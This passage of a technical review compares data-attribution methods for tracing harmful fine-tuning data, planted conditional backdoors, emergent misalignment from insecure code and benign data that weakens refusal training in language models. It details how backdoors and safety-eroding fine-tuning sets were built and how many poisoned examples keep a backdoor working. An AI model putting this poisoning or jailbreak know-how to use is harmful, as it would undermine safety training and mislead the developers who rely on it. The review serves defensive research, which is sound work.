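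Suppose an outlier shifts the parameters by 100 units, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the direction that matters for the query. A typical example shifts them by 5 units, with a cosine of 0.9. Their influences are proportional to 10 and 4.5, so the outlier ranks first. RelatIF ranks them by cosine alone, which puts the typical example first.

Across the 10,000 test digits, the parameter version of RelatIF returned 8,582 different top-ranked images, with an average probability of 0.93. For the name "Vasyukov", it returned Russian names ending in "kov". *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) suggests that some negative findings about influence functions may have come from leaving out normalization.

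The outliers did have real effects, however. Barshan and colleagues deleted the top-ranked training digit for each of 100 test digits and retrained the logistic regression. Deleting the digits that influence functions ranked first raised the test digit's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for those that RelatIF ranked first. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to think that influence functions overestimated the outliers' effects on those queries. The outliers stood out for their effect on everything else, since deleting one moved the parameters about ten times as far. The outlier is therefore worth keeping on the list when the goal is to find the largest removal effect, though RelatIF may be preferable for an explanation specific to the query.

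RelatIF also takes more computation, because it needs a calculation with the inverse curvature for every training example, while an ordinary influence function needs only one per query. Hammoudeh and Lowd's version avoids this by dividing by |g|, which the estimator has already computed.

### What normalization discards

A gradient's length depends partly on how well the model already fits the example, which can mislead, but also on how strongly the example can change the model. Dividing each gradient by its length can therefore hide an influential example. The regression line through nine ordinary points and one outlier has only one parameter, so the division leaves only each gradient's sign. The outlier then scores no higher than an ordinary point, although removing it has 89 times the effect.

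Large models have many directions in which gradients can differ, so such ties are unlikely. But the scores still lose their units, so a GAS score of 0.5 does not measure how much the loss would change without the example, and adding up the scores of a hundred documents does not predict the effect of deleting them. A document that barely affected the model could also get a high score if its small gradients always pointed in the right direction. The leverage correction keeps the units, but it would do little for the planted zeros, because each of the 150 near-copies has very low leverage.

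Gradient length is especially useful for finding wrong labels. Researchers often look for these by self-influence, an example's estimated influence on its own loss. A lone image's wrong label conflicts with the labels of many similar images, so the image is hard to fit and its gradient stays large. The planted zeros also had an arbitrary label, but they all shared it, and it didn't conflict with the labels of any similar images. GAS would be useless for ranking examples by self-influence, because the cosine similarity of a gradient with itself is always 1. RelatIF's second version would preserve the ranking, because it takes the square root of self-influence.

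*Scaling Up Influence Functions* tests self-influence without normalization on a network trained for a long time on handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled. TracIn had an average precision (similar to AUPRC) of 0.72 with all ten checkpoints and 0.40 with only the last. When training included a penalty on large weights, the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.98. The penalty probably stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels closely, which kept the gradients of the mislabelled digits large. Without it, the network can eventually fit even mislabelled digits so well that their low loss reduces their self-influence.

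Later work still uses unnormalized scores for this task. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing attribution methods, includes a benchmark that ranks examples with flipped labels by self-influence. In a test on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, *f-INE* (2025) found that TracIn did about as well as the paper's new method, which beat TRAK and influence functions.

A method's standing can therefore depend on the benchmark. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses two. The first adds the same visual mark to some training images of one class, then checks whether the top-ranked training image for a marked query also has the mark. The second flips labels at random and ranks each training image by its total absolute score over all the test images. Normalization should help with the first, where the answer depends on the query, but it could hurt on the second, where an outlier that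 ranks at the top for every test image may be what the investigator wants to find.

None of the 2022 experiments used a model that generates text, and the largest model had 125 million parameters. The low-loss penalty follows from the chain rule, so it should arise in any model trained with a similar loss, but how much of an estimator's failure it explains has to be measured. Researchers have since examined this by planting harmful instructions in the training data of much larger language models.

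## Harmful instructions and a conditional backdoor in fine-tuning data

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo this. If such examples get into a fine-tuning set, someone will want to trace a harmful response back to them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tried this on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two openly available chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They concluded that influence functions mostly fail on such models and that representation similarity works much better, but their results support a narrower conclusion.

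### Twenty harmful examples

Li and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and paired each with a compliant answer. They mixed these examples with varying numbers of benign instructions and fine-tuned the models using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. With 230 benign examples in the mixture, Llama-2 complied with 90.5% of the other harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 0.5% after training on benign examples alone. For Mistral, the rates were 90.4% and 0%.

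Four methods ranked the training examples for each harmful response (the query). The gradient-only method takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient in the final model, ignoring curvature. LiSSA and DataInf are influence functions that approximate the inverse curvature in different ways. Representation similarity compares last-layer activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

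In the table below, "top-1" is how often the first-ranked example was harmful, and "coverage" is the share of the top 20 examples that were harmful. A random ranking would score about 50%, 25% and 8% on both measures.

| Model | Harmful share | Gradient-only top-1 | Gradient-only coverage | Similarity top-1 | Similarity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 50% | 95.0% | 65.4% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
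| Llama-2 | 25% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 97.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama-2 | 8% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral | 50% | 82.5% | 52.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Mistral | 25% | 35.0% | 26.9% | 98.3% | 47.9% |
| Mistral | 8% | 21.2% | 10.7% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

The paper's text gives 20, 120 and 240 benign examples for the mixtures, but its results table gives 20, 60 and 230. The table is probably right, because 20 out of 80 is 25% and 20 out of 250 is 8%.

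Measured against chance, the gradient-only method performed poorly even when harmful examples were common. In all three mixtures, including the one where half of the examples were harmful, its coverage was barely better than chance on Mistral and between 1.3 and 1.7 times chance on Llama-2. Most of its apparent decline as harmful examples become rarer comes from the fall in the chance level.

The top-1 figure on Llama-2 fell to 0.1%, far below the 8% that a random ranking would get, so something must have pushed benign examples to the top. A plausible cause is a few benign examples with unusually large gradients, like the outliers that Barshan and colleagues found at the top of many lists. In one of the paper's examples, the gradient-only method and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential training example for a harmful response.

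Ranking by similarity nearly always put a harmful example first. But at the 8% share, the top 20 included only about ten of the 20 harmful examples on Llama-2, and about three on Mistral. Such a ranking would be enough to alert a developer to the problem, but would miss too many harmful examples to clean the data.

Two of the paper's other tests show that a gradient method can work even when the relevant examples are a small share of the data. Each test used 1,000 examples in ten categories, each making up 10% of the data, and the task was to match a query to training examples of its own category. The gradient-only method's top-1 accuracy on Llama-2 was 98% when the categories were types of arithmetic problem, but 14% when they were ways of altering a sentence, such as reversing its words. The categories were the same size in both tests, so the difference must come from the tasks.

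### What the answer key assumes

Li and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if it put harmful examples first, which assumes that those examples were the most influential. As a group they clearly were, since the models complied with harmful requests only after training on them. But removing one of the 20 harmful examples would leave 19 that teach the same thing, so even a ranking by exact leave-one-out effects might have failed this test, as with the 150 planted zeros.

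The behaviour measure is also a problem, because the loss on a response covers every word in it, and most of the words in a harmful answer are ordinary English. For one harmful response written as a numbered list, DataInf's top-ranked training example was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper. The recycling example did not teach the model to comply with dangerous requests, but it may well have made that wording and layout more likely. If so, the ranking could be correct for the loss on the whole response, even though the investigator wanted to find the examples that taught the model to comply.

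Similarity doesn't measure the effect of removing an example. The harmful requests resembled each other and differed in topic from the benign ones, so a method could match them without detecting what had changed the model. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones, then added look-alikes to make this shortcut less useful. The look-alikes paired similar unsafe requests with safe responses such as refusals.

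Adding the look-alikes lowered similarity's average AUPRC on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.989 to 0.585. Gradient methods also did worse. LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity after adjusting them for the optimizer, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The attribution methods had selected many of the safe responses. Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

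In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues checked some of their selections by training models on them, but only for tasks such as labelling emotions and altering sentences. Models trained on examples selected by similarity did better on those two tasks than models trained on examples selected by influence functions. This shows that the selected examples were useful for learning the tasks, but not that deleting the top-ranked harmful examples would have made the chat models safe again.

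### Three proposed explanations

Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the influence functions' poor results. One is that damping overwhelms the curvature. They argue that when the Hessian H has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, its damped inverse is close to a constant:

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) · I

where λ is the damping and I is the identity matrix. The influence function would then give the same ranking as the gradient-only method.

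But low rank alone does not justify the approximation, which holds in every direction only if the damping is much larger than the largest curvature. Otherwise, the approximation exaggerates the directions that the data constrain most. With damping of 0.1, for example, the correct multiplier in a direction of curvature 10 is about 0.1, but the approximation gives 10.

In these experiments, though, the curvature probably mattered little, because LiSSA and the gradient-only method had nearly identical scores in most settings. LiSSA also ran for only ten iterations, which limits how much it can amplify directions of low curvature. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how an accurate influence function would perform.

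They also suggest that fine-tuning may not have converged, which would make the gradients unreliable. The gradient methods' accuracy did fluctuate during training, while the similarity method's accuracy stayed high.

The third explanation is that changes in the parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with harmful instructions. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the estimated parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of the same size can have very different predicted effects.

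### A trigger that is harmful in only one context

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li and colleagues argue that attribution methods often disagree because they measure different effects, not because they approximate the same effect badly. The effect depends on three choices: the behaviour measure, the change made to a training example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the training that follows.

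They first tested this on a logistic regression that classified photographs of clothing, where they could compute the effects exactly. They measured how one small training step on each example changed a query's loss and its logit, the raw score that the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. Ranking the examples by change in loss and by change in logit gave two rankings with a Kendall correlation of only 0.41. Both rankings were exact, so better approximation couldn't remove the disagreement.

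Their main test on language models used a backdoor that similarity alone should have trouble tracing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. The trigger was a note about a "calibration protocol". It was harmful only if the question came from a "Review Set" rather than a "Practice Set". The training data contained:

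- 500 poisoned examples, with the trigger, the "Review Set" context and a wrong answer;
- 500 benign-trigger examples, with the trigger, the "Practice Set" context and the right answer;
- 4,000 clean examples without the trigger, half in each context.

The model learned the condition. It gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of triggered "Review Set" questions, while its accuracy stayed at about 94% on triggered "Practice Set" questions and on "Review Set" questions without the trigger. The only harm is a wrong answer to a science question, so this tests conditional behaviour rather than dangerous content.

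Li and colleagues repeated the test on two other models. The average AUPRC scores over three training runs were:

| Method and behaviour measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |
| GradSim, answer logit | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0.448 |
| TRAK, answer logit | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.450 |
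| LESS, answer logit | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.414 |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.626 |
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Changing the behaviour measure greatly improved TracIn on all three models, probably because a poisoned example contains the ordinary, correct explanation and differs from a clean one only in its final answer. The response loss averages over all the tokens, so the answer has little effect on it.

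Suppose the explanation has 40 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of about 0.7 and the poisoned answer a probability of 0.9. Each token's gradient scales with one minus its probability, which is about 0.3 for each explanation token and 0.1 for the answer. If the gradients are otherwise alike, the answer contributes less than 1% of the total. The gradient of the answer logit excludes the explanation tokens and doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. Li and colleagues made both changes at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

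*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilution in long harmful responses, where a few unsafe passages are surrounded by a lot of neutral text. This dilution may also have affected the 2024 experiments.

The behaviour measure can't be the whole explanation, because GradSim, TRAK and LESS stayed near 0.2 on Qwen even with the answer logit. GradSim compares gradients at a single point, while TracIn sums these comparisons over saved checkpoints. The poisoned examples probably had larger gradients before the model had fitted them, so the low-loss penalty could account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues did not test this. They treat one training step and a whole training run as different targets, so under their framework this would also be a difference in target. Without exact effects for a language model, it is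 hard to tell how much of a failure comes from the choice of target and how much from the approximation.

TracIn's advantage disappeared on Llama, where similarity had the highest average score. Llama had learned the backdoor less well, giving the planted answer only 49.0% of the time. But similarity's scores varied greatly between training runs (±0.24 on Llama and ±0.28 on Qwen), so its ranking against the other methods is uncertain.

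The benign-trigger examples show whether a method detects the backdoor's full condition or only the trigger. On Qwen, similarity ranked 21% of them in its top 500, twice as many as a random ranking would. TracIn with the answer logit placed only 0.1% of them in its top 500 on Qwen but 19% on Llama, where it often failed to distinguish harmless uses of the trigger from poisoned ones.

### Matching the measure to the fault

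The answer logit is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on 4,000 clean science questions, plus 500 with wrong answers and 500 with explanations copied from other questions. The methods found the wrong answers with AUPRC scores between 0.64 and 0.94 when they used the answer logit or the answer margin (the answer's lead over the strongest alternative), but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation.

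The reverse was true for the mismatched explanations, where GradSim had an AUPRC of 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin. An investigator who used only one measure would have found one kind of corruption and largely missed the other.

This experiment also shows the limits of similarity more clearly than the harmful instructions did. Similarity scored about 0.10 for both kinds of corruption, no better than chance. The corruption changed an answer or an explanation but not the question, so the corrupted examples did not stand out by topic. Li and colleagues then weighted the similarity score by two signals: how the training loss responds to the model's output, and how the behaviour measure responds to it. The score for wrong answers reached up to 0.984 with both signals, but never exceeded 0.47 with only one.

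Whether the logit works better than the loss also depends on the estimator. In a test on mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, switching from the loss to the logit on a set of correctly labelled images raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421.

The query also has to match the fault. For the conditional backdoor on Qwen, TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.872 when the query contained both the trigger and the planted answer, but 0.308 when it contained the same answer without the trigger. A developer who has seen a wrong answer but hasn't found the trigger would have much more trouble tracing the answer to the training data.

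A query with the trigger but the correct answer scored 0.061, close to the lowest possible score of about 0.052 when 10% of the examples are poisoned. The poisoned examples must have been almost all at the bottom of the ranking, because they made the correct answer less likely. Reading the list from the bottom up would have found them.

### Deleting the poison and retraining

Li and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked examples had caused the backdoor. They deleted 500 examples, or 10% of the data, and retrained Qwen. Attack success below is the share of triggered "Review Set" questions that got the planted answer:

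| How they chose the 500 examples | Share of poison deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| GradSim, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| LESS, answer margin | 23.7% | 80.3% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

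Using TracIn with the answer logit reduced attack success from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost as low as after deleting all the poisoned data. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

Deleting almost a quarter of the poisoned examples made practically no difference, while deleting three quarters worked as well as deleting them all. When about half were deleted, results varied widely between runs, probably because the backdoor remained in some and not in others.

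If 380 of the 500 poisoned examples are enough to keep the backdoor intact, removing any single one must have almost no effect on attack success, so even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence couldn't have found them. TracIn could, because it also assigns influence to examples that others could have replaced.

The table also shows that better detection doesn't always make a model safer. GradSim's selection contained about twice as much poison as a random one, but attack success stayed the same. TracIn with the answer margin left about 126 poisoned examples in place and still removed the backdoor. A developer who only wants to fix the model needs to find enough poisoned examples to remove the backdoor, but may not need to find all of them.

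Some of the averages are uncertain because each method had only three runs. When LESS used the response loss, it deleted only 11% of the poison, yet average attack success fell to 62%, with a spread of ±29 percentage points. One of the retrained models probably failed to learn the backdoor for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Li and colleagues report this test only for Qwen, so it isn't known whether TracIn's weaker ranking on Llama would have been good enough to repair that model.

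### Tracing gradients of activations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, had already combined similarity with information about the response. Their method, representation gradient tracing, works as follows:

1. Use a small sample of data to choose a layer, usually the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it.
2. Record the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request.
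3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. This gives the direction in which the activation would have to change to alter the loss on that response.
4. Join the two vectors, and compare the training example's with the query's by cosine similarity.

The method needs one backward pass per example but no parameter gradients, so it stores only about 14 kilobytes per example for Llama-2-7B. In one comparison on that model, it took 0.37 hours, while an influence function took 20 hours.

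Li and colleagues tested the new method on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In one experiment, 250 of 5,000 training examples were harmful instructions. Its AUPRC, calculated over only the top of the ranking, was at least 0.997 on all three models. LESS scored between 0.59 and 0.73, and the two influence functions scored between 0.02 and 0.22.

The other methods did badly partly because the size of a gradient depends on the length of the response. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short responses, so they can rank high whatever they contain. Normalizing the gradients within each layer raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.117 to 0.332 on Llama-2 and from 0.172 to 0.592 on Llama-3.

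In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in 5% of the examples by adding "TY" to the start of the prompt and an insult to the response. Their method scored 1.000 on every model, and no other method scored above 0.113. But a simple text search for "TY" would probably have scored about as well, because the experiment had no harmless examples with the same prefix. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method can distinguish harmful uses of a trigger from benign ones, as it had to for the conditional backdoor.

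The experiment with factual errors has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues mixed 900 clean examples with 100 questions whose answers replaced silver with sodium, or Canada with Korea. Their method's AUPRC was at least 0.93 in every case. But the corrupted examples shared a subject as well as an error. Including correct examples about silver or Canada would have made the test harder.

These experiments measured detection but did not test whether deleting the top-ranked examples removed the behaviour. The interpretability company Goodfire ran that kind of test with a different method in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It studied OLMo 2 7B, which had started to comply with certain harmful requests after training on human or automated preferences between responses. Goodfire flagged the training data responsible using probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. Filtering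 out the flagged data and retraining considerably reduced the behaviour.

### Harmful examples below one percent

Poison made up 10% of the data in the conditional backdoor test and 5% in two of the representation gradient experiments, so neither study tests extreme rarity. The *DATE-LM* benchmark comes closer, because fewer than 1% of its examples are unsafe. When the data had no look-alikes, LESS still had an average AUPRC of about 0.70 on two models with roughly a billion parameters, compared with less than 0.01 for a random ranking. Jiao and colleagues used a set of unsafe requests and responses as the query, which may have helped by averaging out the wording of any single response. Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the models safer.

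Pan and colleagues tested even smaller shares. They mixed either 97 or 65 unsafe examples with about 41,700 others, which included safe responses to unsafe requests. The paper reports the share as below 0.025%, but these counts give about 0.23% and 0.16%.

To avoid diluting the signal with long model responses, they used a few verified unsafe training examples as the query. A classifier picked out fewer than 200 candidates, and people removed the harmless ones. The method ranked the whole training set by cosine similarity between gradients. On Llama-3-8B, the method had an AUPRC of 0.52 for the 97 examples and 0.74 for the 65, while Wildguard scored 0.45 and 0.86. Because the query came from the training set, some of the examples the method found may have been ones people had already identified.

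Deleting the 100 highest-ranked examples and retraining cut Llama's compliance with unsafe test requests from ten of 20 to one. After filtering with Wildguard, the model complied with three. On the other data set, the method lowered compliance only from 28 of 30 requests to 26. But a model trained on the benign data alone still complied with 20, so even deleting every planted example would have left much of the unsafe behaviour.

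## Harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training data can make a model unsafe, even without any planted examples. Sometimes a safety failure comes from so much of this data that no small set of examples is responsible.

### A hundred ordinary examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for the benign examples that do the most damage. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful test requests. Their candidates came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of instructions and answers, after keyword filters had removed harmful requests and refusals. They scored each candidate against ten illegal requests with compliant answers, in two ways:

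- Representation matching compares the model's activations at the last token of each response.
- Gradient matching compares normalized gradients of the loss on the first ten tokens of the response, which often show whether the model is refusing. An example scores high if its gradient resembles the average for the compliant answers and differs from the average for refusals of the same requests.

They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples and nothing else. Attack success is the percentage of test requests that got a response with the worst harmfulness rating from GPT-3.5:

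| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The full data set | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 65.8%, so the chosen Alpaca examples did at least as much damage. Many of those chosen examples were lists, such as five ways to motivate yourself, or arithmetic problems. The format itself seems to matter, because attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5% when He and colleagues rewrote the responses in random Alpaca examples as lists. They suggest that such data may teach the model to begin with "1." instead of an apology.

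Benign examples therefore differ greatly in how much they damage a model's safety when it trains on them alone. But this doesn't show that the damage from the full data set comes from those 100 examples. He and colleagues did not remove them and retrain on the rest, which contains many other lists and arithmetic problems that could have the same effect. The full-data models also trained for one epoch instead of five, with larger batches, so their lower attack success doesn't show that the other examples protect the model.

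The gradient scores also depended heavily on the comparison with refusals. Without it, training on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked. With it, the rate was 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked. Harmful answers and refusals to the same requests share a topic and much of their language, and subtracting one similarity from the other probably cancels the effect of this overlap.

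Representation matching had no such correction, and it failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on the 100 examples it ranked as most harmful led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it ranked as least harmful.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational.

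All 6,000 training examples contain insecure code, so the cause is not rare. Attribution is difficult because the examples look nothing like the harmful answers.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients reveal the connection. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses each example's gradient so that it can handle very large data sets:

1. In each linear layer, the gradient is a sum, over the example's tokens, of products of two vectors: the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Random matrices shrink each vector to 32 numbers, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix.
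2. The method approximates this matrix as the product of just two vectors, u and v, and stores those 64 numbers instead of 1,024.
3. It does this only for the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early.

The similarity of two examples is then

similarity = sum over layers of (u · u′) × (v · v′)

which is exactly the dot product of the two approximated gradients.

SimpleLoRIF leaves out the curvature correction in LoRIF, the method it simplifies. Reddy and colleagues argue that they only need a ranking, but curvature can change the ranking too. The second step keeps only the largest component of each gradient, so it could also miss a rare fault, such as a short harmful passage in a long document.

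The researchers studied two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model non-coding questions and kept the responses that an AI judge rated clearly misaligned. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by their average similarity to those responses.

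The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. This AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so chance is always 0.5, unlike with AUPRC. The gradients therefore contain some information about the connection, but the scores put about two in five pairs in the wrong order for Qwen and about one in seven for Mistral.

Before the insecure-code training, the same models gave AUCs of only 0.552 and 0.431. A developer screening data in advance would have only those earlier models, so would learn little from the scores. The later scores are also hard to interpret, because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. Some of the separation may reflect how well each model fitted the two sets.

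The choice of harmful responses mattered too. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful responses, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher. In the reverse test, with Mistral's gradients and Qwen's responses, the AUC was 0.832.

### Deleting a fifth of the training data

Reddy and colleagues then applied SimpleLoRIF to Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples for training assistants. They scored each example by comparing it with groups of similar responses drawn from 43,469 unsafe ones. Using a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, they computed the gradients for all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They deleted the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

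They tested the resulting models with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens which makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Attack success, averaged over three training runs, was:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% deleted | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
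| 20% deleted by an AI judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% deleted by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. On Qwen, attack success fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reduction on the 8-billion-parameter Llama was larger, at 40%, but attack success fell by only 4.7 points, and random deletion alone lowered it by 2.0 points.

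SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker by 3.0 to 6.7 points. This attack works towards a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. Performance on tests of general ability changed little. The AI judge rated how unsafe each example was, but deleting the fifth it rated most unsafe barely helped the three smaller models, so the gradients must have reflected something that the judge's ratings missed.

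The comparison also includes the removal test that He and colleagues had not run. Deleting the examples ranked highest by He and colleagues' score changed attack success by less than three points in every model. This is not an exact replication, because Reddy and colleagues used their own version of the score, with different reference examples. But the result fits the earlier concern that examples that break a model's safety when used alone may not be the ones whose removal would restore it.

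SafeTulu is good evidence that cheap gradient scores can improve a large data set. It is much weaker evidence that they can isolate a few culprits. Reddy and colleagues repeated the filtering on Llama 3.2 1B with different amounts of data:

| Share deleted | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 38.0% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 39.0% |

Deleting the top 5% of the ranking, about 47,000 examples, achieved only 3.0 points of the eventual 7.7-point improvement. If a few examples at the top had caused most of the problem, this first cut should have brought most of the benefit. Either the harmful influence is spread over a large part of Tulu 3, or the score scatters the worst examples throughout the top fifth.

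The improvement disappeared entirely at 40%, probably because the filter had begun to delete data that supports safety. Even at 20%, it removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes plain refusals of harmful requests. Refusals cover the same subjects as unsafe answers, which may explain their high scores. A bulk filter can work despite such mistakes if the deleted data do more harm than good overall. But someone looking for ten documents in a million would have to read through all the false positives.

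The deleted examples point to some hypotheses about what weakens safety. In one collection of maths problems, the filter deleted examples with Python error messages 1.71 times as often as usual. In another collection, it deleted requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often as usual. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they did not test this by deleting only examples with direct answers.

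### Tracing a direction in the activations

The loss on a whole response dilutes the signal from its harmful part. *Concept Influence* instead measures a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. If v is that direction and a is the activation vector for a query, the behaviour measure is v · a, and the score is

score = (gradient of v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

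where H and g are the curvature and the training example's gradient, as in an ordinary influence function.

In one example, a misaligned model gave violent advice about revenge, with remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this response to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. The new method traced it to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, most of it from the misaligned half of the training set.

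The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four training sets covered biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths with mistakes. In each set, half the examples were misaligned and half were benign. The researchers deleted the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and had an AI judge score the trait from 0 to 100. On Qwen, Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than ordinary influence functions did for all four training sets.

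Some examples again had a much stronger effect when the model was trained on them alone. *Concept Influence* reports that training on all the code data gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a small subset of highly ranked examples gave about 10%. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the secure code, which made up half of the full set. Llama did not become misaligned when trained on the code data, so there was no effect to trace.

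Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. The speed-up comes from two approximations, which leave out the curvature and the gradients:

- Projection difference takes the activations on the training response, subtracts those on the model's own response to the same prompt, and measures how far the result points along v. It took 142 seconds.
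- The vector filter measures how far the activations on the training response point along v, without the subtraction. It took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than an influence function.

Both approximations worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as biased opinions resemble "evil" answers, but were much less reliable when the two were very different. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may not point in the "evil" direction, even if training on it moves the model that way. This is another example of the weakness of representation similarity, and it affects the cases where the cause is hardest to guess. The methods that used gradients remained more reliable.

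A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. When the vector filter kept only the safest 5% of the data, the model had the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of only 0.8. This result is useful to a developer who can discard 95% of the data, but it doesn't show that the filter could pick out the toxic 2–3%.

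The approach may also help when nobody knows a backdoor's trigger. In a toy experiment with a 33-million-parameter model, the researchers compared the model's internal features before and after backdoor training and used the new features as their directions. This located the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.946, without any information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

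In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that deleting highly ranked examples may have no more effect than deleting random ones. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using influence functions, they ranked 64,000 examples from Tulu 3 by their estimated effect on 300 abstaining answers. They selected 1,600 examples (2.5%) from the top of the ranking, which should strengthen abstention, and 1,600 from the bottom, which should weaken it. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight, and retrained four models with one to seven billion parameters.

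Neither change did reliably better than the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Varying the weight did not help. The results changed when Luo and colleagues kept the selected prompts but replaced the responses with refusals to answer. The percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained was:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
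|---|---|---|---|---|
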